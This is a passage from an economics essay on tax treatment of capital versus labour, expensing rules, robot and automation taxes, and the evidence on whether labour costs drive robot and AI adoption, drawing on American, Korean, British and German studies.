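The biggest uncertainty is how strongly the supply of capital responds to tax. Eric Zwick, commenting on the Brookings paper at the conference, cited estimates of between 6 and 14 from research on the first round of American expensing, at least nine times the paper's figure. Robert Hall suggested that the best capital tax would be around 10% if the response was extremely large. In the formula above, a response of 2 already lowers the rate to about 11% if *m* stays the same.

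Acemoglu replied that one firm can easily attract capital from elsewhere, but the economy's total capital depends on how much people save, which changes less. The paper's estimate comes from wealth tax reforms in places such as Denmark and the Netherlands, where the response over four to eight years was between 0.2 and 0.65. By the paper's calculations, American taxes still favour capital even if the response is 1. This supports the paper's conclusion about the direction of the bias, but the best capital tax could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 27%.

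Zwick also objected that the model includes a flaw in the labour market but none in the capital market, although firms often struggle to borrow. When Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo added an equal flaw to the capital market, the gains in employment and welfare fell by about half. Lawrence Katz, the other discussant, noted that American workers have lost bargaining power in recent decades. If this loss reduced the problem that the 15% represents, it may have offset much of the fall in capital taxes.

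Watson argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that expensing does not favour machines, because it only gives them the same treatment as wages. Watson wrote the article for the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally supports lower taxes on investment. The argument is correct for the tax on profits, but firms also pay payroll tax on wages, and they gain an extra advantage when they deduct interest on a machine whose cost they have already deducted. The effective rates on machines omit the payroll tax on the people who build them, part of which ends up in the machine's price.

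Watson also cites estimates by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman that labour was taxed at only a slightly higher rate than capital in 2018. Those are average rates, which include the tax on high profits from past investments. A firm deciding whether to buy one more machine considers the tax on that machine, and Watson accepts that full expensing reduces that tax to zero for an investment that just breaks even. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether zero is the right rate. Watson thinks it is, because more investment eventually raises wages.

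Zwick doubted that expensing could explain much automation, because it only lets a firm deduct the same amount sooner, which is worth little when interest rates are low. The example of the $1,000 machine supports him, since even the whole fall in the effective tax since 2000 makes such a machine only 4% cheaper to own. That could explain a large rise in automation only if many firms had been close to indifferent between workers and machines.

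The labour figure also has a problem, because it makes no allowance for the pension and old-age health insurance that workers get in return for payroll taxes, although the paper makes this kind of allowance for employer health insurance. If workers valued those benefits at half of what they and their employers pay in, the effective tax on labour would fall by about seven percentage points, to between 18% and 19%, which is roughly the best rate in the simulation. Half may be too generous, because the link between contributions and benefits is loose, especially for health insurance. But the French reforms that Bozio and colleagues studied suggest that workers accept lower pay in return for benefits they can see.

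### Permanent expensing since 2025

The 5% rate is based on the assumption that firms expected full expensing to last, but the 2017 law had already scheduled its end. The share of the price that a firm could deduct in the first year fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025, and was due to reach zero in 2027. In July 2025 Congress restored the full deduction, with no end date, for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. It also let firms immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, which since 2022 they had had to spread over five years.

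The legal profit tax rate is still 21%, so about 5% remains a reasonable estimate of the effective tax rate on equipment and software. If expensing had ended, the yearly cost of equipment would have risen by about 2.5%, on Chodorow-Reich's estimate. The $1,000 machine would then have had to earn about $197 a year instead of $192, raising its effective tax rate from 5% to nearly 15%.

The published simulations start from a 10% capital tax, so they probably understate what the model would predict today. According to the paper's figures, moving from the 2018 system to the best rates would raise employment by about 3.5% and revenue by nearly 7%. If the government used the extra revenue to cut labour taxes further, employment should rise by more than the published 4.02%.

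A permanent deduction may also affect firms differently from a temporary one. When a tax break is about to expire, firms have a reason to buy next year's machine now. Some studies of the earlier, temporary rules may therefore have measured purchases that firms would have made later anyway. A permanent deduction gives firms no such reason to buy early, but they can count on it when they plan a new production line.

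### American places and factories that gained most

Expensing is a national policy, but it helps some industries much more than others. If the normal rules already let a firm deduct 95% of an asset's cost in present value, full expensing adds 5%. For an asset that firms normally deduct slowly, it might add 15%. Two studies used this difference to estimate how the tax breaks affected jobs in the years after 2002, when the first-year deduction was usually between 30% and 50%. On average, the breaks lowered the cost of new investment by about 2.25%.

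*Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) compared American counties by the share of their workers employed in 2001 in the third of industries that gained most from the tax change. That share was 16% in Hunterdon County, New Jersey, and 56% in Atlantic County, 120 miles away. Between 2002 and 2012, the change raised employment by an average of 1.9% more in a county three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up.

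That works out at $53,000 of lost tax revenue per job, which Garrett and colleagues consider expensive, but it is less than a third of the $163,000 in the simulation. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the county study measures relative gains, and some of the new jobs may have come at the expense of other counties. Still, the gap suggests the model may underestimate how many people firms hire when machines get cheaper.

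Employment rose until 2005 and then levelled off, while the stock of equipment kept growing. Total earnings rose briefly, but the gain had almost disappeared by 2012, and earnings per worker never rose. By 2010, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to labour led firms to raise their ratio of capital to labour by more than 1%. The task model predicts this response, an elasticity above one, once firms have had time to automate.

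Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used confidential census records to follow individual factories from 1997 to 2011. Again they compared the third that gained most with the rest:

| Outcome by 2011 | Difference |
|---|---|
| Capital | +7.8% |
| All employees | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other staff | +8.1% |

Employment rose slightly more than capital, so these factories did not become more mechanised on average, and their productivity did not rise. Average earnings fell by 2.7%, but only because the factories hired more young and less educated people, more women and more Black and Hispanic workers, groups that earn less on average. Jobs increased more in industries that were more likely to adopt robots, the opposite of what we would expect if firms had mostly used the tax breaks to replace people.

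Curtis and colleagues conclude that the tax breaks did not lead factories to replace workers with machines. They estimate that lower costs led the factories to use about 10% more of every input, and that this growth explains 90% of the extra production jobs. The rest suggests that machines and production workers are complements, meaning that cheaper machines lead a factory to employ more of these workers even if its output stays the same.

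The lower price of machines alone is difficult to reconcile with growth this large. If machines make up a fifth of a factory's costs, a 2.25% fall in their price lowers total costs by less than 0.5%. Output would rise by 10% only if customers were extraordinarily sensitive to price. The immediate tax saving may have mattered more than the lower cost, particularly for firms that were short of cash. Curtis and colleagues found similar results when they allowed for this in their model. Other changes in the same industries could also have contributed, although the researchers ruled out several, including import competition.

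The two studies share three authors but reach different conclusions about whether machines replaced people. The county study covers the whole economy, and the industries that gained include restaurants, hotels, shops and hospitals. The other study covers only factories. Cheaper equipment may have helped factories expand but allowed service businesses to manage with fewer staff, though neither study tested this directly.

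### More jobs in total, fewer for some workers

A firm can employ more people after it automates and still need fewer of the workers whose tasks the machine took over. Suppose a factory employs 40 packers and 60 other workers, and a tax break leads it to buy a machine that does the work of 10 packers. The factory's costs fall, it lowers its prices, and its sales grow by 20%. It now needs 36 packers and 72 other workers. Total employment has risen from 100 to 108, but the factory has four fewer packers.

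The number of workers the factory needs depends on how much its sales grow. If they grew by only 5%, it would need about 95 people. Sales should grow most where customers can easily switch between suppliers, as in industries that compete with imports. Katz cited a French study in which automation raised employment in such industries, even for less skilled workers, but not in others. Much of that gain may come from taking sales from competitors abroad, and it would shrink if every country offered the same tax breaks.

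*Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (2019), by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang, studies state tax rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment faster. According to Zwick's Brookings comment, the paper found that firms that responded by buying more equipment employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Total employment may hardly change in such cases. Eric Ohrn, who also studied state rules, found that they raised investment but not employment.

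This seems to contradict the census study, in which less educated workers gained most. The type of equipment may explain part of the difference. Tuzel and Zhang looked at computers, which are good at routine office work, while much factory machinery still needs someone to run it. The groups of workers also differ, since some production workers have varied jobs that a machine cannot easily do and some office workers have routine ones. The average factory can therefore hire more production workers while firms elsewhere replace clerks with software.

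The effect on jobs also depends on how firms use new equipment. Curtis and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which firms that received technology subsidies bought advanced machinery and hired more people. They mostly used the machinery to make new products, not to make the old ones with fewer workers. General tax breaks may not have the same effect, because they also go to firms that only want to cut their wage bill, whereas a subsidy office that chooses between applications may favour firms that plan to expand.

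### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea's government did the reverse in 2018, when it made automation slightly more expensive. Since 2002, Korean firms had been able to subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills, in addition to the usual deductions. The credit covered robots, automatic warehouses, design computers and equipment for making computer chips. A new government that wanted big companies to pay more tax then reduced it:

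| Firm size | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

These rates come from Braun's dissertation, *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026), whose first chapter studies the reform and was written with Svea Holtmann and three other researchers. *Don't tax the robot* (Korea Times, 2025) gives the same rates. ITIF, a technology policy institute, reports a cut from 7% to 3% for large firms, which is twice the actual reduction.

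The change was small for any single purchase. After the credit, a $100,000 machine cost a medium-sized firm $97,000, up from $95,000, or about 2% more. According to an earlier study by Kang and colleagues, which Braun cites, only about a quarter of large firms used the credit.

Yet robot installations in South Korea fell by about 28% relative to the same industries in Japan, according to the chapter's introduction. The drop is 30.2% in the detailed results, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3% to 50%. Installations also fell more in South Korean industries where the reform affected a larger share of firms.

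A 2% price increase alone is unlikely to have caused a drop of that size. Installations began to fall in 2017, after the government had announced the cut but while the old credit still applied, when firms should have been hurrying to buy robots. The government also raised the profit tax on the very largest companies in 2018 and reduced their research credits. The researchers excluded companies subject to the higher profit tax from their comparison of individual firms, but the figures for robot installations include them, and they probably buy a large share of the country's robots. The comparison with Japan therefore reflects the combined effect of all these tax changes, and perhaps also a downturn in the Korean electronics industry.

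The comparison of individual firms is cleaner, but it measures investment in all fixed assets and has no figures on robots. It covers 2014 to 2021 and compares affected firms with similar small firms that kept the 7% credit. Investment by affected firms fell by about 3% of their total assets relative to the others. Firms in the sample invested about 6% of total assets in an average year, so this too is a very large response to a small change.

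Accounts of what happened to jobs disagree. The summary of an earlier version, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, states that affected firms increased employment. In the full results in Braun, the average increase was 2%, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also split the firms by size and age, on the assumption that larger and older firms find it easier to borrow:

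| Change relative to unaffected firms | Easier to borrow | Harder to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, as a share of total assets | no clear change | −5.5 points |
| Employees | about +4% | no clear change |
| Total staff costs | no clear change | no clear change |
| Sales | about +6% | no clear change |

Employment clearly rose only at the firms that could borrow more easily. Their staff costs hardly rose, so they may have hired mostly low-paid workers. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern at firms with yearly revenue between 50 and 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), where employment rose by about 3.8% while pay per worker fell.

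The researchers conclude that these firms replaced robots with people. This is plausible, but the firm data do not show which firms bought robots, so nobody observed it. The difference in hiring between the two groups is also weak evidence, because the estimates of about 4% and 2% are too imprecise to tell apart, though the difference in investment is much clearer.

They also argue that the old credit had led firms to buy robots that were not worth having, because operating profit rose by almost a fifth at affected firms that could borrow easily. Any subsidy is likely to cause some waste, but the extra machines a firm buys because a credit is two percentage points higher should fall short of paying for themselves by only about 2% of their price. Giving up those machines could not raise profits nearly that much, so these firms were probably growing for other reasons, which may also explain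 some of their hiring.

The Korean results therefore provide some evidence that a tax on automation would reduce investment, but much weaker evidence that it would create jobs. Firms that cut investment without hiring anyone fit the American pattern in reverse, since some firms grow less when equipment becomes more expensive. The effects might also differ elsewhere. South Korea had about 1,000 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2021, compared with 397 in Germany. Korean firms may already have installed robots wherever they were most useful. If so, a similar tax in a less automated country would discourage investment in machines more valuable than those discouraged in South Korea.

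## Whether AI adoption responds in the same way

South Korea's tax credit covered equipment that firms bought and kept. A firm that pays for AI by use has nothing to buy upfront and can cancel at any time. AI also does office work that pays far above the minimum wage, and its price is falling quickly. These differences should weaken the link between labour costs and adoption. So far, no study seems to have shown an effect of wages or payroll taxes on AI use with evidence as good as that for robots.

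### When the machine is cheap

The British payroll tax rise of April 2025 added about £930 a year, or 2.4%, to the cost of employing a clerk on £35,000. If the clerk works 1,700 hours a year and an AI subscription costs £300 a year, the subscription had to save 13.2 hours of the clerk's time a year to cover its cost before the tax rise, and 12.9 hours afterwards. That difference of about twenty minutes is unlikely to have changed many firms' decisions.

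Much of the cost of using AI is staff time, which a payroll tax also makes more expensive. Say a task takes an hour by hand and costs $50 in staff time. An AI system does it for $1, but someone has to check the result. The system is cheaper if checking takes less than 58.8 minutes, and a 10% rise in labour costs raises that limit only to 58.9 minutes. If the system costs $20 per task, the same rise moves the limit from 36 minutes to about 38. Labour costs should therefore affect the adoption of expensive AI, such as a system built for one firm, more than the adoption of a chatbot.

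In surveys of firms in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025, on average about 4% gave cost as a reason for not using AI, while nearly a fifth gave reasons such as missing expertise, poor data or incompatible equipment (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Some of those other reasons are also a matter of cost, since a firm can usually hire the expertise it lacks. AI companies may also need to charge more later. Still, if price holds back so few firms, making labour slightly more expensive relative to AI is unlikely to persuade many more to start using it.

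### Payroll tax, benefits and dismissal costs

The minimum wage doesn't affect most office jobs, so the costs that matter are payroll tax, benefits and dismissal costs. An employer saves payroll tax and benefits only when it pays fewer people or pays them for fewer hours. If an AI tool saves each of eight salaried clerks an hour a day, it frees a full working day, but the firm still pays for eight clerks' health insurance until one of them leaves. Benefits that cost the same for every employee give the firm a reason to manage with seven clerks, but dismissal costs encourage it to wait until someone resigns.

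Dismissal costs may matter more for AI than for robots. An office adopting AI has no machine to buy, so severance pay and reorganising work may be its largest upfront costs.

Cette and colleagues found that strict hiring and firing rules were associated with less AI use in industries where jobs turn over quickly. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), a European Commission paper, also found less AI use under stricter employment protection across OECD countries, particularly in large established firms. The pattern was weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganising its staff. The paper explains the result with a model in which reorganisation costs rise with firm size, so even a very productive firm may decide against AI.

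The result on job turnover is puzzling, though, because firms in industries where people leave often can automate jobs without dismissing anyone, so strict rules should matter least there. Perhaps these industries need to change their workforce constantly, which makes any restriction expensive. Because Cette and colleagues compared industries within countries, their result doesn't show the average effect of strict rules. It also covers only 15 national legal systems.

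*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used American firms' payment records from 2021 to 2025 to compare firms that had relied heavily on freelancers from online marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT appeared with firms that had not. It found that firms replaced freelancers with paid AI services. Firms generally pay no payroll tax or benefits for freelancers and can stop using them at any time, so if payroll costs were the main reason to adopt AI, freelancers should have been among the last people firms replaced. But AI could also do much of their work early on, such as writing short pieces.

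In every American state except Montana, an employer can dismiss someone because AI has taken over the job, while a Chinese court has ruled against such layoffs, according to The Next Web. AI use is higher in the United States than in Europe, where dismissal is usually harder. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes an important part of that gap to differences in workers and firms, and also links AI use to management practices and to whether employers encourage it. Payroll taxes do not explain the differences within Europe in any simple way. Sweden and Denmark are both among the heaviest users of AI, yet Swedish employers pay a payroll tax of about 31% and Danish employers pay hardly any.

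### What British firms did after the tax rise

The British tax rise is the obvious place to look for an effect, because it was large and recent and it applied to office jobs. The Bank of England runs a regular survey of finance chiefs, the Decision Maker Panel. It asked them how they expected to respond to the increase, and later how they had responded. They could choose several answers:

| Response to the tax rise | Expected, November 2024 to January 2025 | Reported, August to October 2025 |
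|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% |

These figures come from the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025). The list of answers did not include automation or AI. A firm that replaced a clerk with software would probably have chosen "fewer employees", as would a firm that closed a branch. The only alternatives were "other", which 12% picked, and "none of the above".

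The low figure for wages suggests that labour did become more expensive for most firms, at least in the first months. But it counts firms, not amounts, so it doesn't show what share of the tax workers bore. Employment fell by 4.5% in the year to November 2025 at firms that reported cutting staff because of the tax, and grew by 2.1% at the others. The gap between the two groups was already 2.9 percentage points a year earlier, after the announcement but before the tax rose, so some of the firms that cut staff may have been struggling anyway. Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The expected impact of changes in National Insurance Contributions on UK firms*, estimated that the announcement lowered firms' expected employment growth by 1.4 percentage points.

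AI can explain only part of those job cuts. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which includes answers from the same British panel, reports that over 80% of firms in several countries said AI had not affected their employment in the previous three years. If British firms are typical, AI had affected employment at fewer than 20% of them, while 44% had cut staff because of the tax, so more than half of the firms that cut staff must have done so without AI. But executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the following three years, so the connection may become stronger.

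### When managers say they are automating

Other British surveys did ask about automation, and the answers range from about a fifth of firms to six in ten. The CIPD (2025), the professional body for personnel managers, surveyed over 2,000 employers in the winter before the tax rise. Among those that expected higher employment costs, 21% planned to introduce or increase automation such as AI, twice as many planned to raise prices, and 24% were cancelling or scaling down investment. S&P Global's *UK companies expect significant impacts on prices and employment* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 32% of firms planned to invest in productivity in response to the tax and minimum wage rises, and some mentioned AI in their comments. In the same survey, 22% of firms planned to cut investment.

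The highest figure comes from a poll by S&W, a professional services group, in which six in ten firms were developing technology and automating more to replace people, according to City AM's *Further job cuts needed to cope with tax raid, businesses warn*. Personnel Today reports that S&W polled 500 owners of businesses with a turnover of at least £5 million, so the sample leaves out most small firms. In another poll, commissioned by the consultancy BCG, 51% of British business leaders planned to redirect investment from staff to AI. DIGIT suggests that rising employment costs could be the reason, but this is a guess.

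Even a direct answer about motives is weak evidence. A manager may blame an unpopular tax for a purchase the firm would have made anyway. A finance director who approves an AI project because it will pay for itself within a year may give "efficiency" as the reason, but is responding to labour costs, because they determine how soon the project pays for itself.

Data on firms' actual use of AI is slightly better evidence. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) analysed 672 responses to a British Chambers of Commerce survey, mostly from small and medium-sized firms. In early 2026, 54% used AI, up from about a third in 2025 and 23% in 2023. The tax rise came between the last two surveys, but AI use also grew rapidly in countries without it. In the EU data that Cette and colleagues used, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI rose from about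 3% in 2021 to 15% in 2025.

Firms under pressure were also no more likely than others to use AI. About 65% of firms that expected to grow used it, compared with 45% of those that expected to shrink, and profit margins made no clear difference. This doesn't rule out an effect of labour costs, because a firm under pressure may have more reason to save labour but less money and management time to spend on new tools.

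Most firms using AI had only generic tools such as ChatGPT, and 3% of these firms had reduced staff because of AI. Among the 65 firms with a bespoke system, tailored to their own operations, the share was about a fifth. That is only about 13 firms, so the exact share is uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. By autumn 2025, 17% of British employers expected AI to reduce their headcount, mainly in clerical, junior managerial, professional and administrative jobs, according to CIPD's *Labour Market Outlook Autumn 2025* (2025).

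A good test would compare firms that the tax hit hard with similar firms that it hit less. The increase was steepest for low-paid part-timers, but many of them work in shops, cafés and care homes, where AI can do little of the work, so offices that employ part-timers would be more useful to study. The tax change added about £1,430 a year to the cost of two half-time clerks on £17,500 each, against £930 for one full-time clerk on £35,000. If a difference of that size affects adoption, bookkeeping firms with many part-timers should have adopted more AI than those with few.

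### Firms with expensive staff

*The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) found that AI adoption was more common at firms with higher labour costs, although firm size was the best predictor. About 11% of the firms used AI and 28% planned to within two years. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used configuration files on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to measure the use of AI agents across occupations. It found more use in better-paid occupations.

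However, high pay is a poor measure of how costly labour is. An engineer who earns twice as much as a clerk may also produce twice as much, in which case the firm has no more reason to replace the engineer than the clerk. AI is also good at many tasks in well-paid jobs. In the GitHub data, agent use was more closely related to whether AI tools could do an occupation's tasks than to the occupation's wage.

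Causation can also run from AI to pay. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of European firms, estimates that AI raised productivity by 4% without reducing employment. A firm that gains this much can afford higher wages, and it would then look like a firm that adopted AI because its staff were expensive. Studies of robots avoided such problems by using minimum wage rises and tax reforms that firms had not chosen. There seems to be no comparable study yet of how wage floors or payroll taxes affect AI adoption.

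### Telling German tax advisers what machines can do

One experiment randomly varied what firms knew but did not change their labour costs. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed everyone on the official register and received 1,736 usable responses, half of them from firms with nine employees or fewer.

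The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax jobs a computer could already do. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw only its own estimates. The others also saw expert estimates for the two less skilled jobs, the two more skilled jobs, or all four. The experts, from the research institute of Germany's employment agency, put the share at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly all the advisers surveyed had guessed lower. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

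A change in beliefs of that size raised the share of firms planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from 71%. Plans to hire and dismiss people did not measurably change. Firms expected profits to grow by an extra 2.6 percentage points and wages by an extra 0.3. The effect on expected costs could easily be due to chance.

So German tax advisers do not seem to have adopted AI to cut their wage bills. Their fees are largely fixed by law, and clerks are scarce, with more than three vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023. A firm can therefore use AI to serve clients it would otherwise have turned away. Danish evidence also shows wide adoption without job losses. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that most employers in occupations exposed to AI had introduced chatbots, with no measurable effect on earnings or hours.

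Brüll and colleagues also matched the respondents to job adverts from April to August 2025 and found no effect. But only 1.3% of firms would normally have advertised in that period, and the estimate does not rule out an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points, more than a third of that share. The adoption result is also limited because it measures firms' plans rather than their purchases. In addition, the expert figures covered computers in general. Ordinary accounting software could do most of a tax clerk's listed tasks before generative AI existed, so some firms may have planned to buy AI because of what older software could do.

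The experiment still shows that ignorance holds back adoption even when labour costs stay the same. It does not show how large a wage or tax rise would have had the same effect as the information. In the task model, firms know what a machine can do, but many firms in the experiment did not. Higher labour costs might affect such firms mainly by prompting managers to find out, so adoption could respond more than the small change in relative prices would suggest.

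### How far the robot estimates reach

*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* estimates that robot adoption rises 8% after a 10% minimum wage increase, but this estimate does not transfer to AI. Few factories buy robots, so an 8% rise may mean fewer than 20 extra adopters per 10,000 firms. Where 54% of firms already use AI, it would mean more than 400 per 10,000, and price is rarely what stops the remaining firms. It would be better to measure how much firms spend on AI than whether they use it. The closest precedent is Dai and Qiu's finding that American IT budgets rose after minimum wage increases, but that concerned pay at the bottom of the scale.

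The robot evidence is most relevant to bespoke AI systems, which cost a lot to set up and which British firms already associate with job cuts. A large firm deciding whether to build one for its claims department faces much the same calculation as a factory considering a robot, and a higher payroll tax could persuade it to go ahead. The tax should hardly affect whether a firm buys a chatbot subscription, but it may affect what the firm does with the time the chatbot saves, because a higher tax gives it more reason to leave a post empty when a clerk resigns.

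## The economic case for and against a tax on automation

A firm may replace a clerk with software only because it pays payroll tax on the clerk and not on the software. A government can respond by taxing the two alike, or by taxing the software more heavily than the clerk. People call both policies a robot tax, but the arguments for them are different.

Suppose that without taxes a worker would cost $100 a day and a machine $105. A 10% payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $110, so the firm buys the machine. The firm would choose the worker if the tax treatment were neutral, whether the government abolished the payroll tax or also taxed the machine at 10%. But if the machine costs $95 before tax, the firm buys it even under neutral treatment. To save the worker's job, the government would need an extra tax of more than 5% on the machine alone.

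*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, defines a robot tax as a way to restore neutrality between human and automated labour. Showing that the tax system favours machines is enough to justify such a tax. A tax that goes beyond neutrality needs another justification, because it stops firms from using machines that are cheaper than workers even without a tax advantage.

### Why production should be left alone

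In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a theorem that counts against a tax on automation. It holds that a government should raise money by taxing what people earn and buy, not the goods that firms use to make other goods, such as robots. The economy then gets as much output as it can from the labour and capital that people supply, which economists call production efficiency.

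In the example, a tax that makes the firm keep the $100 worker instead of the $95 machine wastes $5 a day, assuming the worker could be equally useful elsewhere. Without the tax, the firm would buy the machine, and the government could divide the $5 saved between the firm and the worker, leaving both better off.

The theorem allows different tax rates on labour and capital, and in the Brookings paper by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo the optimal rates differ. But once the government has set both rates optimally, it has no reason to interfere with firms' choices between workers and machines.

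The theorem rests on demanding assumptions. The government must be able to tax every kind of labour at its own rate, so that a clerk and an engineer with the same income could pay different amounts. It must also be able to tax away any pure profits. Markets must be competitive, people must be able to borrow, and firms must not harm each other in ways that their own costs leave out. Each argument for an automation tax drops at least one of these assumptions.

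### Workers who cannot change occupation

In practice, governments tax people according to their income rather than their occupation. *Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) examines the consequences of this limit. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but can observe only people's income.

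Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour, non-routine workers earn $40, and the government supports anyone who earns $40,000 a year. A routine worker earns that much in 2,000 hours and a non-routine worker in 1,000, so some non-routine workers will cut their hours to claim the support. If a robot tax raises the routine wage to $22 and lowers the non-routine wage to $38, a non-routine worker has to work 58% as long as a routine worker to earn the same income, up from 50%. Fewer of them will then cut their hours to claim support, so the government can be more generous to the people it wants to help.

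A robot tax works only if robots change the relative pay of routine and non-routine workers. If one non-routine worker could always do the work of two routine workers, their relative pay would never change, and the tax would reduce output without helping anyone.

In the full model, people choose an occupation before they start work and keep it for a 40-year career. The best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that. (The paper's detailed results give 8.5%, 3.1% and 0.8%.) The tax is higher at first to help older workers who cannot change occupation, and it falls because generous support for routine workers would discourage young people from training for other jobs.

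The first decade in this calculation is 1988 to 1997, so the tax would have ended in 2017. The schedule would have to restart for AI, beginning with the people who trained for office jobs that AI can now do. The model also assumes that young people can tell which occupations are safe, which is much harder now than when machines mostly took over routine work.

The promise to end the tax also has a problem. In every later decade, some routine workers will be too old to retrain, and the government could help them by taxing robots again. Young people who expect this have less reason to train for non-routine work. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that their solution requires the government to keep a promise it will later want to break.

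They also reject a more popular argument, which Bill Gates made in 2017, that a robot tax should replace the tax revenue lost when jobs are automated. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so the government has no overall loss to make up.

Other models of this type disagree mainly about timing. Uwe Thuemmel's model has three occupations, including non-routine manual jobs, and Guerreiro and colleagues describe its results as broadly consistent with their own. Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici found that the tax on equipment should rise over time and never end, but their model has no technical progress and no choice of occupation. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) extend this work to AI and find that a government should start taxing it once it is capable enough that cognitive workers begin to consider switching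 to manual jobs. That tax would begin late, whereas the robot tax of Guerreiro and colleagues is highest at the start.

### Calculating the tax from pay data

These results depend on detailed assumptions about how robots and workers produce things. Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, avoid most of them by using measured effects on pay. In simplified form, their rule is:

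**best robot tax = average over all earners of (marginal income tax rate × earnings relative to spending on robots × response of work to pay × effect of robots on pay gaps)**

The marginal income tax rate is the share of a person's next dollar of earnings that goes to tax. The last term is the percentage by which the gap between one pay level and the next widens when the number of robots rises by 1%.

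One argument for a robot tax is that fewer robots mean slightly narrower pay gaps. The government can then make the income tax less progressive and still leave people at every pay level as well off as before. Lower marginal rates encourage people to work more, which raises revenue. Each increase in the robot tax is worthwhile as long as this extra revenue covers the output the increase wastes. Setting the tax this way requires no judgement about how much the rich should give up for the poor, because nobody ends up better or worse off.

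Under this rule, the best tax would be zero if robots reduced everyone's pay by the same percentage, because relative pay would not change. If AI reduced high salaries by more than low wages, the best policy would be a subsidy.

In an April 2022 draft, Costinot and Werning use evidence on American robots to estimate that the best tax is between 3.78% and 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022), an MIT News article about the published version, reports a range of 1% to 3.7%. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best tax may fall as automation and inequality increase, because each further robot can have a smaller effect on pay gaps.

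Even these small taxes may not be worthwhile. In Costinot and Werning's numerical example, large taxes or subsidies on machines make sense only when the income tax is badly designed, and even then they achieve very little, whereas reforming the income tax can achieve much more. The rule also assumes a competitive labour market, so it does not account for people who want a job at the going wage and cannot find one.

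### When too few people have jobs

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo base their case on those people. Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 a day and a machine costs $99. At their estimated tax rate of 25.5%, the worker keeps $74.50. If people who lose a job typically have to accept 15% less, the worker would have been willing to do the work for about $63. The firm saves $1 by using the machine, but unless the worker finds another job, society loses about $36, the difference between the $99 of resources the machine uses and the $63 the worker's time is worth.

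A tax of slightly more than 1% on the machine would prevent this loss. A machine that costs $40 is worth using despite the lost job, so there should be no extra tax on it. For this reason, the automation tax in the Brookings paper exempts tasks in which machines have the advantage. Firms would automate other tasks only if that cut the cost by more than 10.15%.

An automation tax is different from a tax on capital in general. A factory that adds machinery to an already automated task replaces nobody, and it may need more people for the remaining tasks. That is why some of the paper's simulations combine an automation tax with a lower tax on capital.

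The argument for an automation tax depends on the tax system favouring machines and on the government being unable to correct this directly. The government may, for example, need the revenue from labour taxes or fear that investors will move abroad. If it could set taxes on labour and capital freely, the best policy in the same model would include no automation tax. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo mention two exceptions: the labour market may work worse for some tasks than for others, and inventors may be neglecting technologies that help workers because they are developing ones that replace them.

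Katz, one of the paper's discussants, doubted that tax officials could identify which machines to tax. They can distinguish software from a building, but not whether a program replaces an accountant or helps her. Katz also worried about mistaking an important invention for so-so automation. Self-driving lorries might seem only to replace drivers at a small saving, yet they could make transport so cheap that new markets and local delivery jobs appear. Zwick, the other discussant, expected firms to relabel their equipment to avoid the tax. American consultants already help firms reclassify parts of new buildings to qualify for faster deductions.

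Acemoglu agreed that the practical side of an automation tax needed rethinking. If the tax is impractical, he said, the government could instead reduce payroll taxes and the excessive subsidy to capital. That would bring the tax system closer to treating capital and labour neutrally.

The argument is also weaker for AI than for robots, because it may not hold when automation follows a technical breakthrough. If a new AI model can suddenly do for $1 what used to take $50 of staff time, the saving is far above 10% unless someone has to spend most of an hour checking the result.

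### Displaced workers who cannot borrow or retrain

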